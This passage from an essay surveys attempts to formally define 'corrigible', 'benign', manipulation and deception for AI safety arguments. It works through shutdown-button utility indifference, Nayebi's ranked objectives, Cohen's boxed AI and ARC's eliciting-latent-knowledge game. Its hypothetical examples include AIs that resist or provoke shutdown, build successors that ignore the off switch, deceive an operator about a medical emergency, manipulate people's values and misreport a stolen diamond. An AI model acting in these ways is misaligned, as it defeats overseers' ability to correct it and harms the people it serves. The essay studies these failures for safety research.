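A customer who has the rewritten text of both programs can give C's text to D, and D will output 1, however unreadable the text is. A customer who can only run the programs on the company's website has no text of C to give to D and has practically no chance of guessing a, so C looks exactly like a program that always outputs 0. A customer can therefore learn something from the text that they can't learn by running the programs. No rewriting can prevent this, because the rewritten C still has to do what C does. Barak and colleagues then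 combined the two programs into one.

This definition failed for a different reason than the others. It was clear and arguably expressed what people meant by "unreadable", but no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. A security argument that assumed one could would have had a false premise.

Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, and one of them is obfuscated, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one it was. This doesn't sound like a promise of secrecy, because it doesn't specify anything that the obfuscator must hide.

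In 2007 Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed why indistinguishability obfuscation is worth having. Suppose some other method could turn a program P into an equivalent program P* that hides its workings very well. Once the two programs are padded to the same length, an indistinguishability obfuscator produces versions of P and P* that nobody can tell apart. Anyone who has P* could obfuscate it themselves, so the obfuscated version of P* reveals nothing that P* doesn't. Since nobody can tell the obfuscated version of P from that one, it reveals nothing more either. In this sense indistinguishability obfuscation hides as much as any method could, though nobody knows exactly how much that is.

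Cryptographers published the first plausible construction in 2013, and found that the weaker definition was enough for many of obfuscation's intended uses. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built an obfuscator whose security followed from assumptions that cryptographers already considered well founded. The impossibility proof had helped by giving researchers a reason to stop looking for a kind of obfuscator that couldn't exist.

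### What the successes had that the failures lacked

Nearly everyone agreed on some clear cases of each notion. Smith doesn't know who will get the job, nine planets is a better guess than nine billion, and the man in the story dies. Clear cases are therefore not enough for a successful definition. Agreement about knowledge is also limited. Sosa has come to accept that Henry does know he is looking at a barn. Other philosophers consider a nervous student who thinks he is guessing the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but gets it right because he once learned it. They disagree about whether he knows the date, or even believes his answer.

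The table compares the failures with the more successful cases of computability, randomness and the effects of actions.

| Notion | Did separate definitions agree? | What people wanted the definition for | How long the first major proposal lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | Yes | Proving that no method exists | 5 years, but Turing's 1936 definition still stands |
| Randomness | Only within rival groups | Several different theorems | 20 years |
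| Effects of actions | Yes | Predicting what an action will do | Pearl's definition still stands |
| Knowledge | No | Disputed | The counterexamples are older than the definition |
| Closeness to the truth | No | Explaining scientific progress | More than 10 years |
| Persistence of facts | Yes, on the wrong answer | Predicting what will be true later | About a year |
| Unreadable programs | No, one was impossible and another was not | Protecting software, building encryption | The paper that studied it also refuted it |

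The row on persistence shows that formal definitions can agree and still be wrong. Three logics that looked quite different all allowed the gun to become unloaded without anyone unloading it, the kind of systematic error that Georg Kreisel had worried about. All three worked by making as many normal assumptions as possible, without any preference about which to make first. They also had no separate support comparable to Turing's analysis of a person calculating.

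Having a task for the definition made a bigger difference, mainly because people then knew what to do after a failure. Cryptographers could give up the virtual black box and check which applications still worked with a weaker definition. Reiter could restrict the problem to cases where a complete list of actions was available, and programmers could then use the result. Philosophers can't retreat from a failed definition of knowledge in the same way, because they don't agree on what the definition is for. Craig's proposal supplies a task, but philosophers still disagree about whether that makes the counterexamples acceptable.

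Having a task in mind for a definition helps only if somebody tries the definition out on it. Popper wanted his definition of verisimilitude to help explain how progress is possible, but that didn't require anyone to compare two actual theories step by step. Such a comparison would have shown within minutes that the definition failed. Anyone who proposes a definition of "benign" could start by working out in full what it implies for two very simple AIs, one clearly benign and one clearly not.

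The time a definition has survived is weak evidence that it is correct unless we know how hard people have tried to refute it. The rule about abnormalities was refuted after about a year because Hanks and McDermott set out to test it. A definition of "benign" that nobody has refuted in ten years might be correct, or it might have a flaw that nobody has found yet, as Popper's definition of verisimilitude did in 1970.

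### Causation as a model for AI safety

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered the study of causation as a model for AI safety research. His MIRI essay *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* describes how philosophers spent centuries clarifying how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Pearl and others turned part of the question into mathematics, and engineers then wrote software that can infer causal relations from data in seconds. Muehlhauser thought each problem in building a safe AI was somewhere on the same path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering.

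Muehlhauser gave examples of progress. Douglas Hofstadter had suggested that people who reason alike should cooperate, since each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion, and researchers seemed to have formalized most of this idea. They had also formalized toy versions of the question of how an AI can safely modify itself. He stressed that the toy versions were meant to provide insight, and that nobody claimed to have solved the original problem.

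Muehlhauser also warned that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but seem much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. He wrote that it falls short for subtle reasons, though some very sophisticated thinkers had claimed that it solved the problem of learning from experience. One known gap, familiar from Goodman and Miller, is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a short command for "grue", the method would start out favoring the hypothesis that emeralds are grue. Enough evidence outweighs the choice of language, but no fixed amount is enough for every language. Muehlhauser thought that a philosophical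 mistake of this kind could be fatal in building the first self-improving AI.

Causation illustrates his warning better than he showed. Someone who heard only that mathematicians had formalized causation could easily assume they had settled the court's question as well as the doctor's.

It is also risky to take any single success as a model. Computability, information and causal effects come to mind because textbooks teach them, but a list of 10 such successes doesn't show whether people tried to formalize 20 important notions or 1,000. If they tried 1,000, the chances of formalizing "benign" look much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Jerry Fodor, remarks that few interesting concepts have turned out to have traditional definitions. That suggests a low success rate, although philosophers usually require a definition to fit every conceivable case, and an engineer or a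 cryptographer can often manage with less.

Successful formal definitions also look more complete in hindsight than they were. People now tend to use "computable" to mean what Turing defined, so they rarely notice what the older notion left open. If researchers adopt a formal definition of "benign" and teach it for thirty years, it may seem obviously right even if it leaves out something dangerous.

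The failures described here are also a selected sample. Gettier's cases and the Yale shooting problem are famous because they are short and easy to remember, and Popper's definition is famous because the proof against it is simple. Many other attempts probably ended when researchers lost interest, without anyone finding out whether the notion was impossible to define or just difficult.

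## Attempts to define "corrigible" and "benign" mathematically

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal words in alignment proposals with formal definitions. To be useful in a safety argument, a definition should give the right answer in clear cases, which is Carnap's requirement of similarity. It must also be possible to build an AI that meets the definition, and the argument must still work when the definition replaces the informal word.

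### Making an AI indifferent to its off switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody is sure of and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very clever AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it would have no reason to interfere with them.

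In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong published *Corrigibility*, a paper with the same title as Christiano's later essay. It informally describes a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or assists many forms of correction. Such an AI doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it even as it changes itself or builds other AIs.

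They then studied one small part of this, a shutdown button. They assumed that the AI maximizes the average value of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and set five conditions:

1. If people press the button, U must give the AI a reason to shut down.
2. U must not give the AI a reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. U must not give the AI a reason to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
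4. U must give the AI a reason to build other AIs, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the AI should maximize Uₙ, its normal utility function, which is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want.

In their model, the AI takes an action a, finds out whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. The obvious design uses Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ, a utility function that rewards shutting down, if somebody does. But if the AI expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming.

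Utility indifference adds a correction f(a) that makes the two cases equally good:

- U = Uₙ if nobody presses the button
- U = Uₛ + f(a) if somebody does
- f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

Here E stands for the average. When carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, f(a) is 8, so the AI expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues proved that this AI shuts down when people press the button, because the correction depends only on the first action and can't affect the AI's choice afterwards. They also proved that the AI always prefers the first action with the higher value of E[Uₙ | no press, a], so it chooses as if it were certain that nobody will press the button.

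This causes the design to fail condition 4, about successors. Suppose the AI is writing software to control construction machinery. Software that ignores the button is worth 10 if nobody presses it and −100 if somebody does, because the machinery keeps running. Software that obeys the button takes slightly longer to write, so it is worth 9.99 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does. The AI compares 10 with 9.99 and writes the software that ignores the button. The −100 makes no difference because the correction rises to 110 to compensate.

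The design also fails conditions 2 and 3, which were the reason for making the AI indifferent. Suppose Uₙ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI only watches the coin, E[Uₙ | no press] is 5. But the AI could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which raises E[Uₙ | no press] to 10, so the AI builds the arm. If somebody else had built an arm that presses the button after heads, the AI would remove it. An AI that couldn't reach the button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

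Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin, but that the problem with successors would be harder to fix. It is also unclear how much effort the AI should put into making sure its successors obey the button. An AI told to do whatever it takes might waste enormous resources on repeated checks. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an AI that is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building first could take days.

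An AI that met all five conditions would still lack much of what people mean by "corrigible". It might resist a programmer who wanted to change its goals without shutting it down, and it wouldn't have to report a broken safety measure. However, the formula made it possible to find the failures with a few lines of arithmetic. They are easy to miss in the phrase "indifferent to being shut down", which sounds harmless.

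### Five ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an AI assistant five separate objectives. In the simplest version, the assistant is considering an action, such as sending an email. It can act immediately, which disables its off switch; turn itself off; or wait for a person to either approve the action or turn the assistant off.

| Rank | Objective | Score |
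|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or turning itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, down to −1 if it changes completely |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement it makes is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if other measures, such as whether the power supply works, stay the same, down to −1 |
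| 5 | The task | Between −B and B, depending on how useful the result is |

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that safety comes before usefulness. For example, if B is 1 and the weights are 14, 7, 6, 5 and 1, waiting instead of acting without approval gains 28 points for deference. The other four objectives together can change the total by at most 7 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 26 points, so waiting always scores higher.

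Nayebi proves that in this one-round game the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, makes only true statements and keeps its impact low. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. This avoids the problem with the coin, because building an arm to press the button would lower the scores for higher-ranked objectives. The assistant waits because waiting earns the most points, so the guarantee is less surprising than it may sound.

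The definition gets at least one clear case wrong. The score for access to the switch falls whenever the chance that the switch works changes, up or down, so an assistant loses as many points for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. But Soares and colleagues had listed repairing safety measures as part of being corrigible.

Truthfulness also requires less than honesty usually does. An assistant that wants approval to buy some shares could truthfully report that their price rose 40% last year and leave out that the company has just lost its main customer. If the task score rewards buying the shares, the assistant has a reason to report selectively in this way.

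Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, in which the assistant can create other assistants. The new assistants meet the condition on successors because he assumes that each one inherits the same five objectives. The extension also allows for small errors in the learned scores and imperfect planning by the assistant. It puts an upper bound on the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible.

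The limit applies only if the assistant is very shortsighted. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a point in the next round is worth γ points now. The theorem requires certain safety margins, calculated from the weights, to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where the fifth weight is multiplied by B in the sum. One of these margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight because the first three weights are larger. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, and γ must be less than 1/9. An assistant that discounts the next round so heavily would be useless for planning a long project. Even then, the formula multiplies the errors by a factor that exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. The real chance of failure may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

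The theorem also requires the learned scores to be nearly right in every possible history, including histories unlike anything in training. Nayebi regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting enough data. Yudkowsky doubted that training would achieve this when he objected to the reasoning "We train for X and get X". So Christiano's induction remains unproven with this definition too. The theorem covers successors that inherit the objectives exactly, but distillation trains a new model to imitate a team, and somebody would still have to show that the new model has the same objectives.

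Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people implies the other. A corrigible assistant does harm if its supervisor approves harmful actions, and an assistant that ignores its off switch may still do good. In the one-round game, the result is not harmful on average if shutting down is not harmful on average and the supervisor turns the assistant off whenever the available information favors doing so. The second assumption is hard to meet when the assistant understands the situation much better than the supervisor.

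### Checking an agent that somebody has altered

Someone might break into a system and replace its five objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent and its surroundings, whether the agent will ever violate his definition. The result follows from the halting problem and, like other such results, does not rule out a proof about a particular agent.

He adds that an efficient randomized test can decide whether an agent has any chance of misbehaving within a fixed number of steps. This seems too strong. Suppose an agent picks a guest list at random and misbehaves only if the list satisfies all of a host's conditions. It has some chance of misbehaving exactly when a suitable list exists, so the test would solve 3-SAT efficiently, which no known algorithm does. A few hundred trial runs would still probably reveal a failure that happens in 1% of runs,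 but could easily miss one that happens once in a billion.

### "Asymptotically benign"

In 2019 Michael Cohen presented an AI design online and argued that, given enough time, the AI would become "benign" and as intelligent as a human. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the revised design.

The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the AI gets no reward for the remaining time. It tries to maximize only its reward for the current episode. Any effect it has on the outside world comes after those rewards are final, so taking over the world would not increase them. A human mentor chooses the AI's actions in some episodes, but less and less often over time, and Cohen and colleagues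 prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

However, the AI has to learn how its rewards work, and it might get this slightly wrong by concluding that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the evidence as well as the correct one. The AI might then try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the number.

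Cohen and colleagues respond by making the AI favor theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. A theory in which events outside the room affect the current rewards has to track the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory.

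They call a theory benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that the AI's actions in the current episode cannot affect through the outside world. They assume that any sufficiently accurate non-benign theory needs more memory than the true one. From this they prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the AI eventually uses only benign theories approaches 1.

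Wei Dai objected to the word "benign" when Cohen presented the first version. Dai pointed out that it now mainly meant not seeking power outside the box, which matched neither ordinary usage nor any earlier technical definition. This "benign" AI would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Dai also asked what would happen if the operator described their symptoms to the AI and asked whether they needed emergency treatment. If the true answer was yes, the AI would say no, because otherwise the operator would leave and the rewards would stop.

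Cohen replied that by "benign" he meant only that the AI has no goals in the outside world that would help it get reward, and that the intuition behind the word was "not existentially dangerous". Dai thought this still claimed too much, because the AI might persuade the operator of an appealing but harmful idea that then spread outside. Cohen considered such a catastrophe unlikely, since nothing in the AI would be aiming for it. But he gave Dai a $20 prize for the objection and changed "benign" in the title to "unambitious", which he said was what he had formally shown. The published paper calls the AI unambitious and keeps "benign" as a technical term for the AI's theories about the world.

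The new name is much more accurate. The old one could have led readers to think the theorem proved that the AI wouldn't harm its operator. Even the narrower property is some way from practical use, because the AI would have to simulate the entire world, and the theorem gives no date by which the AI becomes unambitious. The definition also refers to the state of the real world, which Cohen and colleagues don't define.

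The property wouldn't repair Christiano's induction either, because it depends on the sealed room and he wanted AIs that people could use freely and competitively. In the discussion, Christiano made the related criticism that an AI rewarded by an operator gives answers that look good to a person rather than answers that are good, so people who relied on it would fall behind others whose AI advisers had more freedom.

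### Counsel and manipulation

An AI can avoid being shut down by disabling its shutdown button or by talking people out of wanting to press it. Most people would call the AI incorrigible in either case. But good advisers also change what people want, so a formal definition has to distinguish their kind of influence from the AI's.

The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that notions such as corrigibility can be defined mathematically. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that they seem simple only within a mistaken picture of how people work, in which a person's free will causes actions but has no causes of its own. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and that person presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated them.

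Everything a person wants has causes, such as hunger, upbringing and conversations with others. An AI that understood these causes well enough could predict how people would respond to anything it did, much as an engineer predicts how a machine will behave. Byrnes therefore expects the idea of manipulation to restrain an AI less as it gets better at understanding people. He also notes that whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" tends to depend on whether they like it. An AI with a goal of its own could gradually shift a society's norms towards that goal and regard every step as helpful advice.

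Byrnes considers several ways to define manipulation:

| An AI manipulates people if it… | Objection |
|---|---|
| makes their values differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing | Simply telling people true facts can change what they want |
| moves them away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection | Such reflection may have no definite result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to have so abstract a goal |
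| chooses its words in order to change what they end up wanting | To explain something difficult, an AI has to aim at changing people's beliefs, and beliefs affect desires |
| has an unusually large effect on their goals | Good advice can have a large effect too |

He concludes that manipulation, corrigibility and empowerment probably have no True Names, or at least none that would be useful for alignment.

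Max Harms, who had proposed the comparison with an AI that does nothing, replied that it should apply only to what people want for its own sake. The AI could mention that a store is closed, which changes a person's plans, but it shouldn't tell intense stories about the suffering of pigs to make the person care more about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection. The comparison handles ordinary facts well, but Harms regards it as a stopgap because it also discourages conversations that change people's values in ways they would welcome.

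John Wentworth offered a reason to think that a True Name exists. An intelligent system solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones, and it could never finish anything complicated if the parts working on these overwrote one another's goals. So every general intelligence needs some form of non-manipulation between its parts. Wentworth admitted that this doesn't show what the concept is. Byrnes answered that human minds aren't divided so neatly, and that people stay on track by keeping the larger goal at the back of their minds. Even if Wentworth is right about the parts of a mind, those parts have assigned goals, and a person who is still deciding what to want may need a different kind of protection.

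Another commenter thought that people could manage without an exact boundary for what counts as manipulation. They could tell an obedient AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation, and to ask about doubtful cases. A critic imagined that the AI also had a slight preference for a world full of pink ponies. It could then look for ways to change people's minds that they wouldn't call manipulation at the time, but that would horrify them if the whole process were described in advance. The defender replied that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't look for such loopholes. That may be true, but the defender is then assuming the kind of motivation that the definition was supposed to help establish.

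One proposal in the discussion, which a commenter traced to the Alignment Research Center, comes closer to a formal rule. For each action the AI could take, it considers the future version of a person that would result. It takes an action only if these possible versions, on the whole, approve of it. Suppose an extremely persuasive advertisement would make someone want a world full of paper clips. The version who saw it might approve, but most of the versions who never saw it would be appalled, so the AI wouldn't show it.

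The rule gets this clear case right, but its result depends on how much weight each future version of you gets. If one experience would make you care more about cats, the AI has to weigh the version of you that had it against the version that didn't. Equal weights would move your values about halfway, and other weights would move them more or less. People would have to choose the weights using their informal sense of which influences are fair.

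A safety argument can avoid this difficulty if the AI doesn't need to affect anyone's values, as with a program that only schedules trains. Christiano's argument faces it because his corrigible AI is supposed to help people clarify their preferences.

### Deception and intention in causal models

Deception has been easier to define than manipulation because it concerns false beliefs, and whether a belief is false doesn't depend on whether anyone minds having it. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition in 2023 using causal models similar to Pearl's. Roughly, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the deceiver doesn't believe.

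They define belief by behavior. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it had observed that the statement is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting. To test this, we ask whether some other action would have served the agent just as well if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

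For example, a car dealer tells a buyer that a car's brakes work, knowing that they are faulty. If the buyer had been certain to believe this anyway, the dealer could have kept quiet and still made the sale. So the dealer intended the false belief, and the statement was deceptive. A dealer who thought the brakes worked would have been mistaken but not deceptive.

This definition covers both clear cases of lying and true statements chosen to mislead, so it fills one of the gaps in Nayebi's truthfulness score. An AI could avoid deception under this definition by never trying to create false beliefs. But the definition doesn't cover an AI that changes what people value using only true beliefs. A safety argument that needs "does not manipulate" therefore can't substitute "does not deceive".

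Soares and colleagues had already argued in 2015 against subtracting points from an AI's utility whenever it meets a definition like this one. An AI that still benefits from misleading its programmers would have a reason to search for unusual ways of influencing them that the definition doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread, where it competes with the heating coil. They wanted a design that gives the AI no reason to mislead anyone, and utility indifference was their attempt to find one.

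## Testing an argument while its terms stay informal

Researchers have proposed formal definitions for words like "corrigible" and "benign", but these cover only part of what most safety arguments need. People can still find faults in an argument without defining its terms, just as a detective can find a flaw in an alibi without defining "guilty".

### The builder and the breaker

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies alignment mostly in theory. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes ARC's method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train an AI. A breaker then describes a concrete situation in which the training would seem to succeed but produce an AI that behaves badly. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible or propose a new way to train the AI.

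They played the game using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to account for the swap, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone. The builder's task is to train a part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" according to what the AI knows.

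The builder's first idea is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. The breaker replies that training could produce either of two reporters. One translates the AI's knowledge into human terms. The other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in the easy cases, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people mislabel 1% of the cases, the second reporter scores 100% because it copies their mistakes, while the honest one scores 99%. But when the AI swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the second reporter says that the diamond is safe.

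Later rounds went like this:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's answer |
|---|---|
| Have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened | The reporter could imitate an extremely careful person, who would spot any trick a human can invent but not one that relies on unknown physics |
| Use AI assistants to teach people more science, so that they can label harder cases | Training might discover facts much more cheaply than science does, so the AI would still know things that people don't |
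| Prefer the simplest reporter, because translating should be simpler than imitating a whole person | If the AI represents the world atom by atom, translating could be more complicated than imitating |
| Prefer a reporter that uses only early steps of the AI's calculation, before it has predicted the whole video | If a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, the AI can tell early on that people will believe the diamond is safe |

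Christiano and colleagues leave "knowledge" undefined and require the breaker to describe a clear case. The question must be about something concrete that the AI understands, the answer must be plainly wrong, and the AI must be using the truth to make its predictions. Philosophers' disagreements about fake barns therefore don't affect the game. They would matter if a proposal failed only in disputed cases, but Christiano and colleagues think reaching that point would already be significant progress.

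A good counterexample shows that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would probably fail, because the counterexample only has to be possible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose this strict rule because a method that works on today's AI might stop working on a more capable one before anyone has time to replace it. ARC acknowledges that the rule may lead it to miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models.

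In 2022 the researcher Abram Demski suggested a more flexible version of the game. A builder who finds a counterexample unlikely can add an explicit assumption that rules it out and then claim only that the method will probably work. Demski also saw the game as a way to find which words most need defining, because those words keep coming up when people try to settle a round.

A critic replied that breakers push researchers to plan around one speculative danger after another, until they are working on strange proposals and have dismissed ordinary training without trying it. Demski answered that the builder may run an experiment. The critic accepted this and said the complaint was about how people usually play. Demski also admitted to being biased against experiments because it is hard to know whether results from today's systems will apply to much more capable ones.

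Demski's version also lets people count how many assumptions can fail before no argument for safety is left. Suppose one argument relies on assumptions A and B, another on B and C, and another on A and C. If any single assumption is false, one argument is left. Demski warned that people can inflate this count by accepting weak arguments.

### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

People can respond to a counterexample by changing the proposal or by changing what its words mean. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied the second response in *Proofs and Refutations*, in which an imaginary class discusses polyhedra (solids with flat faces). In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that a polyhedron's number of vertices (corners) minus edges plus faces always seemed to be 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

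The teacher presents a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so the total should be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. The total again stays the same.
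4. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

A student then describes a cube with a cubic hollow inside it. The inner and outer surfaces each have 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Another student objects that this isn't a real polyhedron, and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos called this move monster-barring. The new definition saves the formula only until someone finds another counterexample. A square picture frame has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 instead of 2, so the student would have to change the definition again.

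Finding the step of the proof that fails is more useful. If we cut a face out of the hollow cube's outer surface and flatten the rest, the inner surface is still a closed box, so step 1 fails. Step 1 also fails for the picture frame, because its surface won't lie flat after losing one face. Cauchy's proof therefore works for polyhedra whose surface can be flattened in this way and whose faces have no holes, since a hole in a face would make step 2 fail. Mathematicians later explained the exceptions. If no face has a hole, the total is 2 for each separate closed surface, minus 2 for each tunnel. That gives 2 + 2 = 4 for the hollow cube and 2 − 2 = 0 for the frame.

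A revised definition is more likely to be progress if people can apply it before they know whether the claim is true. For example, we can check whether a surface can be flattened without counting its vertices. But developers who say that a harmful AI was never really benign are using the failure to decide what "benign" means. It would be better to limit the argument to, say, AIs without internet access, because a critic can check that in advance.

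A revised safety argument also has to cover the systems people plan to use. An argument that covers only AIs that never communicate with anyone is not much use, whereas Euler's formula is still interesting if it leaves out hollow solids.

ARC's restriction to clear questions is a revision of this kind. People can usually judge whether a question is clear before they see the AI's answer, so the restriction does more than protect the claim. It is harder to say whether honest answers to clear questions are enough for safety. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance they are, because people who stay safe and have time to grow wiser can settle the difficult questions later. But they recognize that people's values could go wrong gradually without those people ever noticing.

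### Trying several meanings of "benign"

Another test is to list several more exact meanings of an informal word, which philosophers call precisifications, and check whether all the premises are true under the same one. Suppose a company argues:

1. Our chatbot is benign.
2. If we train a benign chatbot on our product manuals, it will still be benign.
3. A benign chatbot won't reveal customers' passwords.
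4. So our chatbot won't reveal customers' passwords after we train it on the manuals.

| Meaning of "benign" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did no harm in 10,000 test conversations | True | The company can repeat the tests | False, because somebody may ask in a way that the tests didn't cover |
| Has no harmful aims | Plausible | Plausible | False, because a thief could pose as a customer and trick it |
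| Does no harm, whatever anyone types | Almost certainly false | Doubtful | True |

Each premise looks acceptable under at least one meaning, but no single meaning makes all three acceptable. The company could weaken the conclusion and claim only that the chatbot won't reveal passwords out of malice. Premise 3 would then be true under the second meaning, and the company would know that it needs evidence about the chatbot's aims, which the test conversations don't provide.

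It could also replace "benign" with "has never had access to customers' passwords". The company can check premise 1 from its records. Premise 2 is true if the manuals contain no passwords, and premise 3 is true apart from lucky guesses. This gives a good argument for the original conclusion without using the word "benign".

An argument like this needs only one suitable meaning, but a conclusion is safer if it is true under every reasonable meaning, as some claims about random sequences are. The philosopher Kit Fine used this idea in 1975 to analyze vague words, and it gives an answer to the paradox of the heap. The paradox relies on the rule that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. If "heap" means at least 100 grains, the rule fails at 100, and if it means at least 1,000, the rule fails at 1,000. The rule is false wherever we draw the line, even though nobody knows where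 to draw it.

The same is true of the amplification argument's rule that a small change to a benign AI always leaves it benign. If a series of small changes can turn a benign AI into a malign one, the rule is false under every exact definition of "benign" that classifies those two AIs correctly.

This test is good at catching arguments that switch between meanings. It can't establish that the premises are true, and it covers only the meanings that somebody thought to list. Some of the listed meanings may still be vague, as "harmful aims" is, but people only have to make a meaning more exact if whether a premise is true depends on how they do it.

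### Heuristic arguments

Many safety arguments rely on the claim that nothing in a system pushes it towards harm, so a disaster would require an unlikely coincidence. Mathematicians use similar reasoning about statements they can't prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to formalize this kind of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Doing so would not require a definition of "benign".

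Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. When they wrote, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we know of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime, we can multiply the two probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² pairs. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 5,200 pairs.

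This estimate ignores some connections between x being prime and x + 2 being prime. If x is a prime larger than 2, x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But x is not a multiple of 3 (unless it is 3), which makes x + 2 more likely to be a multiple of 3 and multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Corrections for all the primes raise the estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. The true number is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because smaller numbers are more often prime, and allowing for this gives about 8,250.

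The same reasoning can also fail completely. It predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. A heuristic argument is therefore open to revision whenever somebody notices another connection.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimate. They knew of no program with all the listed properties.

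Even small cases are difficult. In one example, a circuit with three random inputs ends in a gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. Each of those earlier gates outputs 1 with probability 3/8. If they were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. But they share an input and tend to output the same value, so the true probability is 25%.

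### The program in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often an AI would cause a catastrophe. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. If each has a chance of one in a million and they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the AI on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three separate chances. The estimate depends heavily on independence. If some hidden mechanism made the three conditions always occur together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

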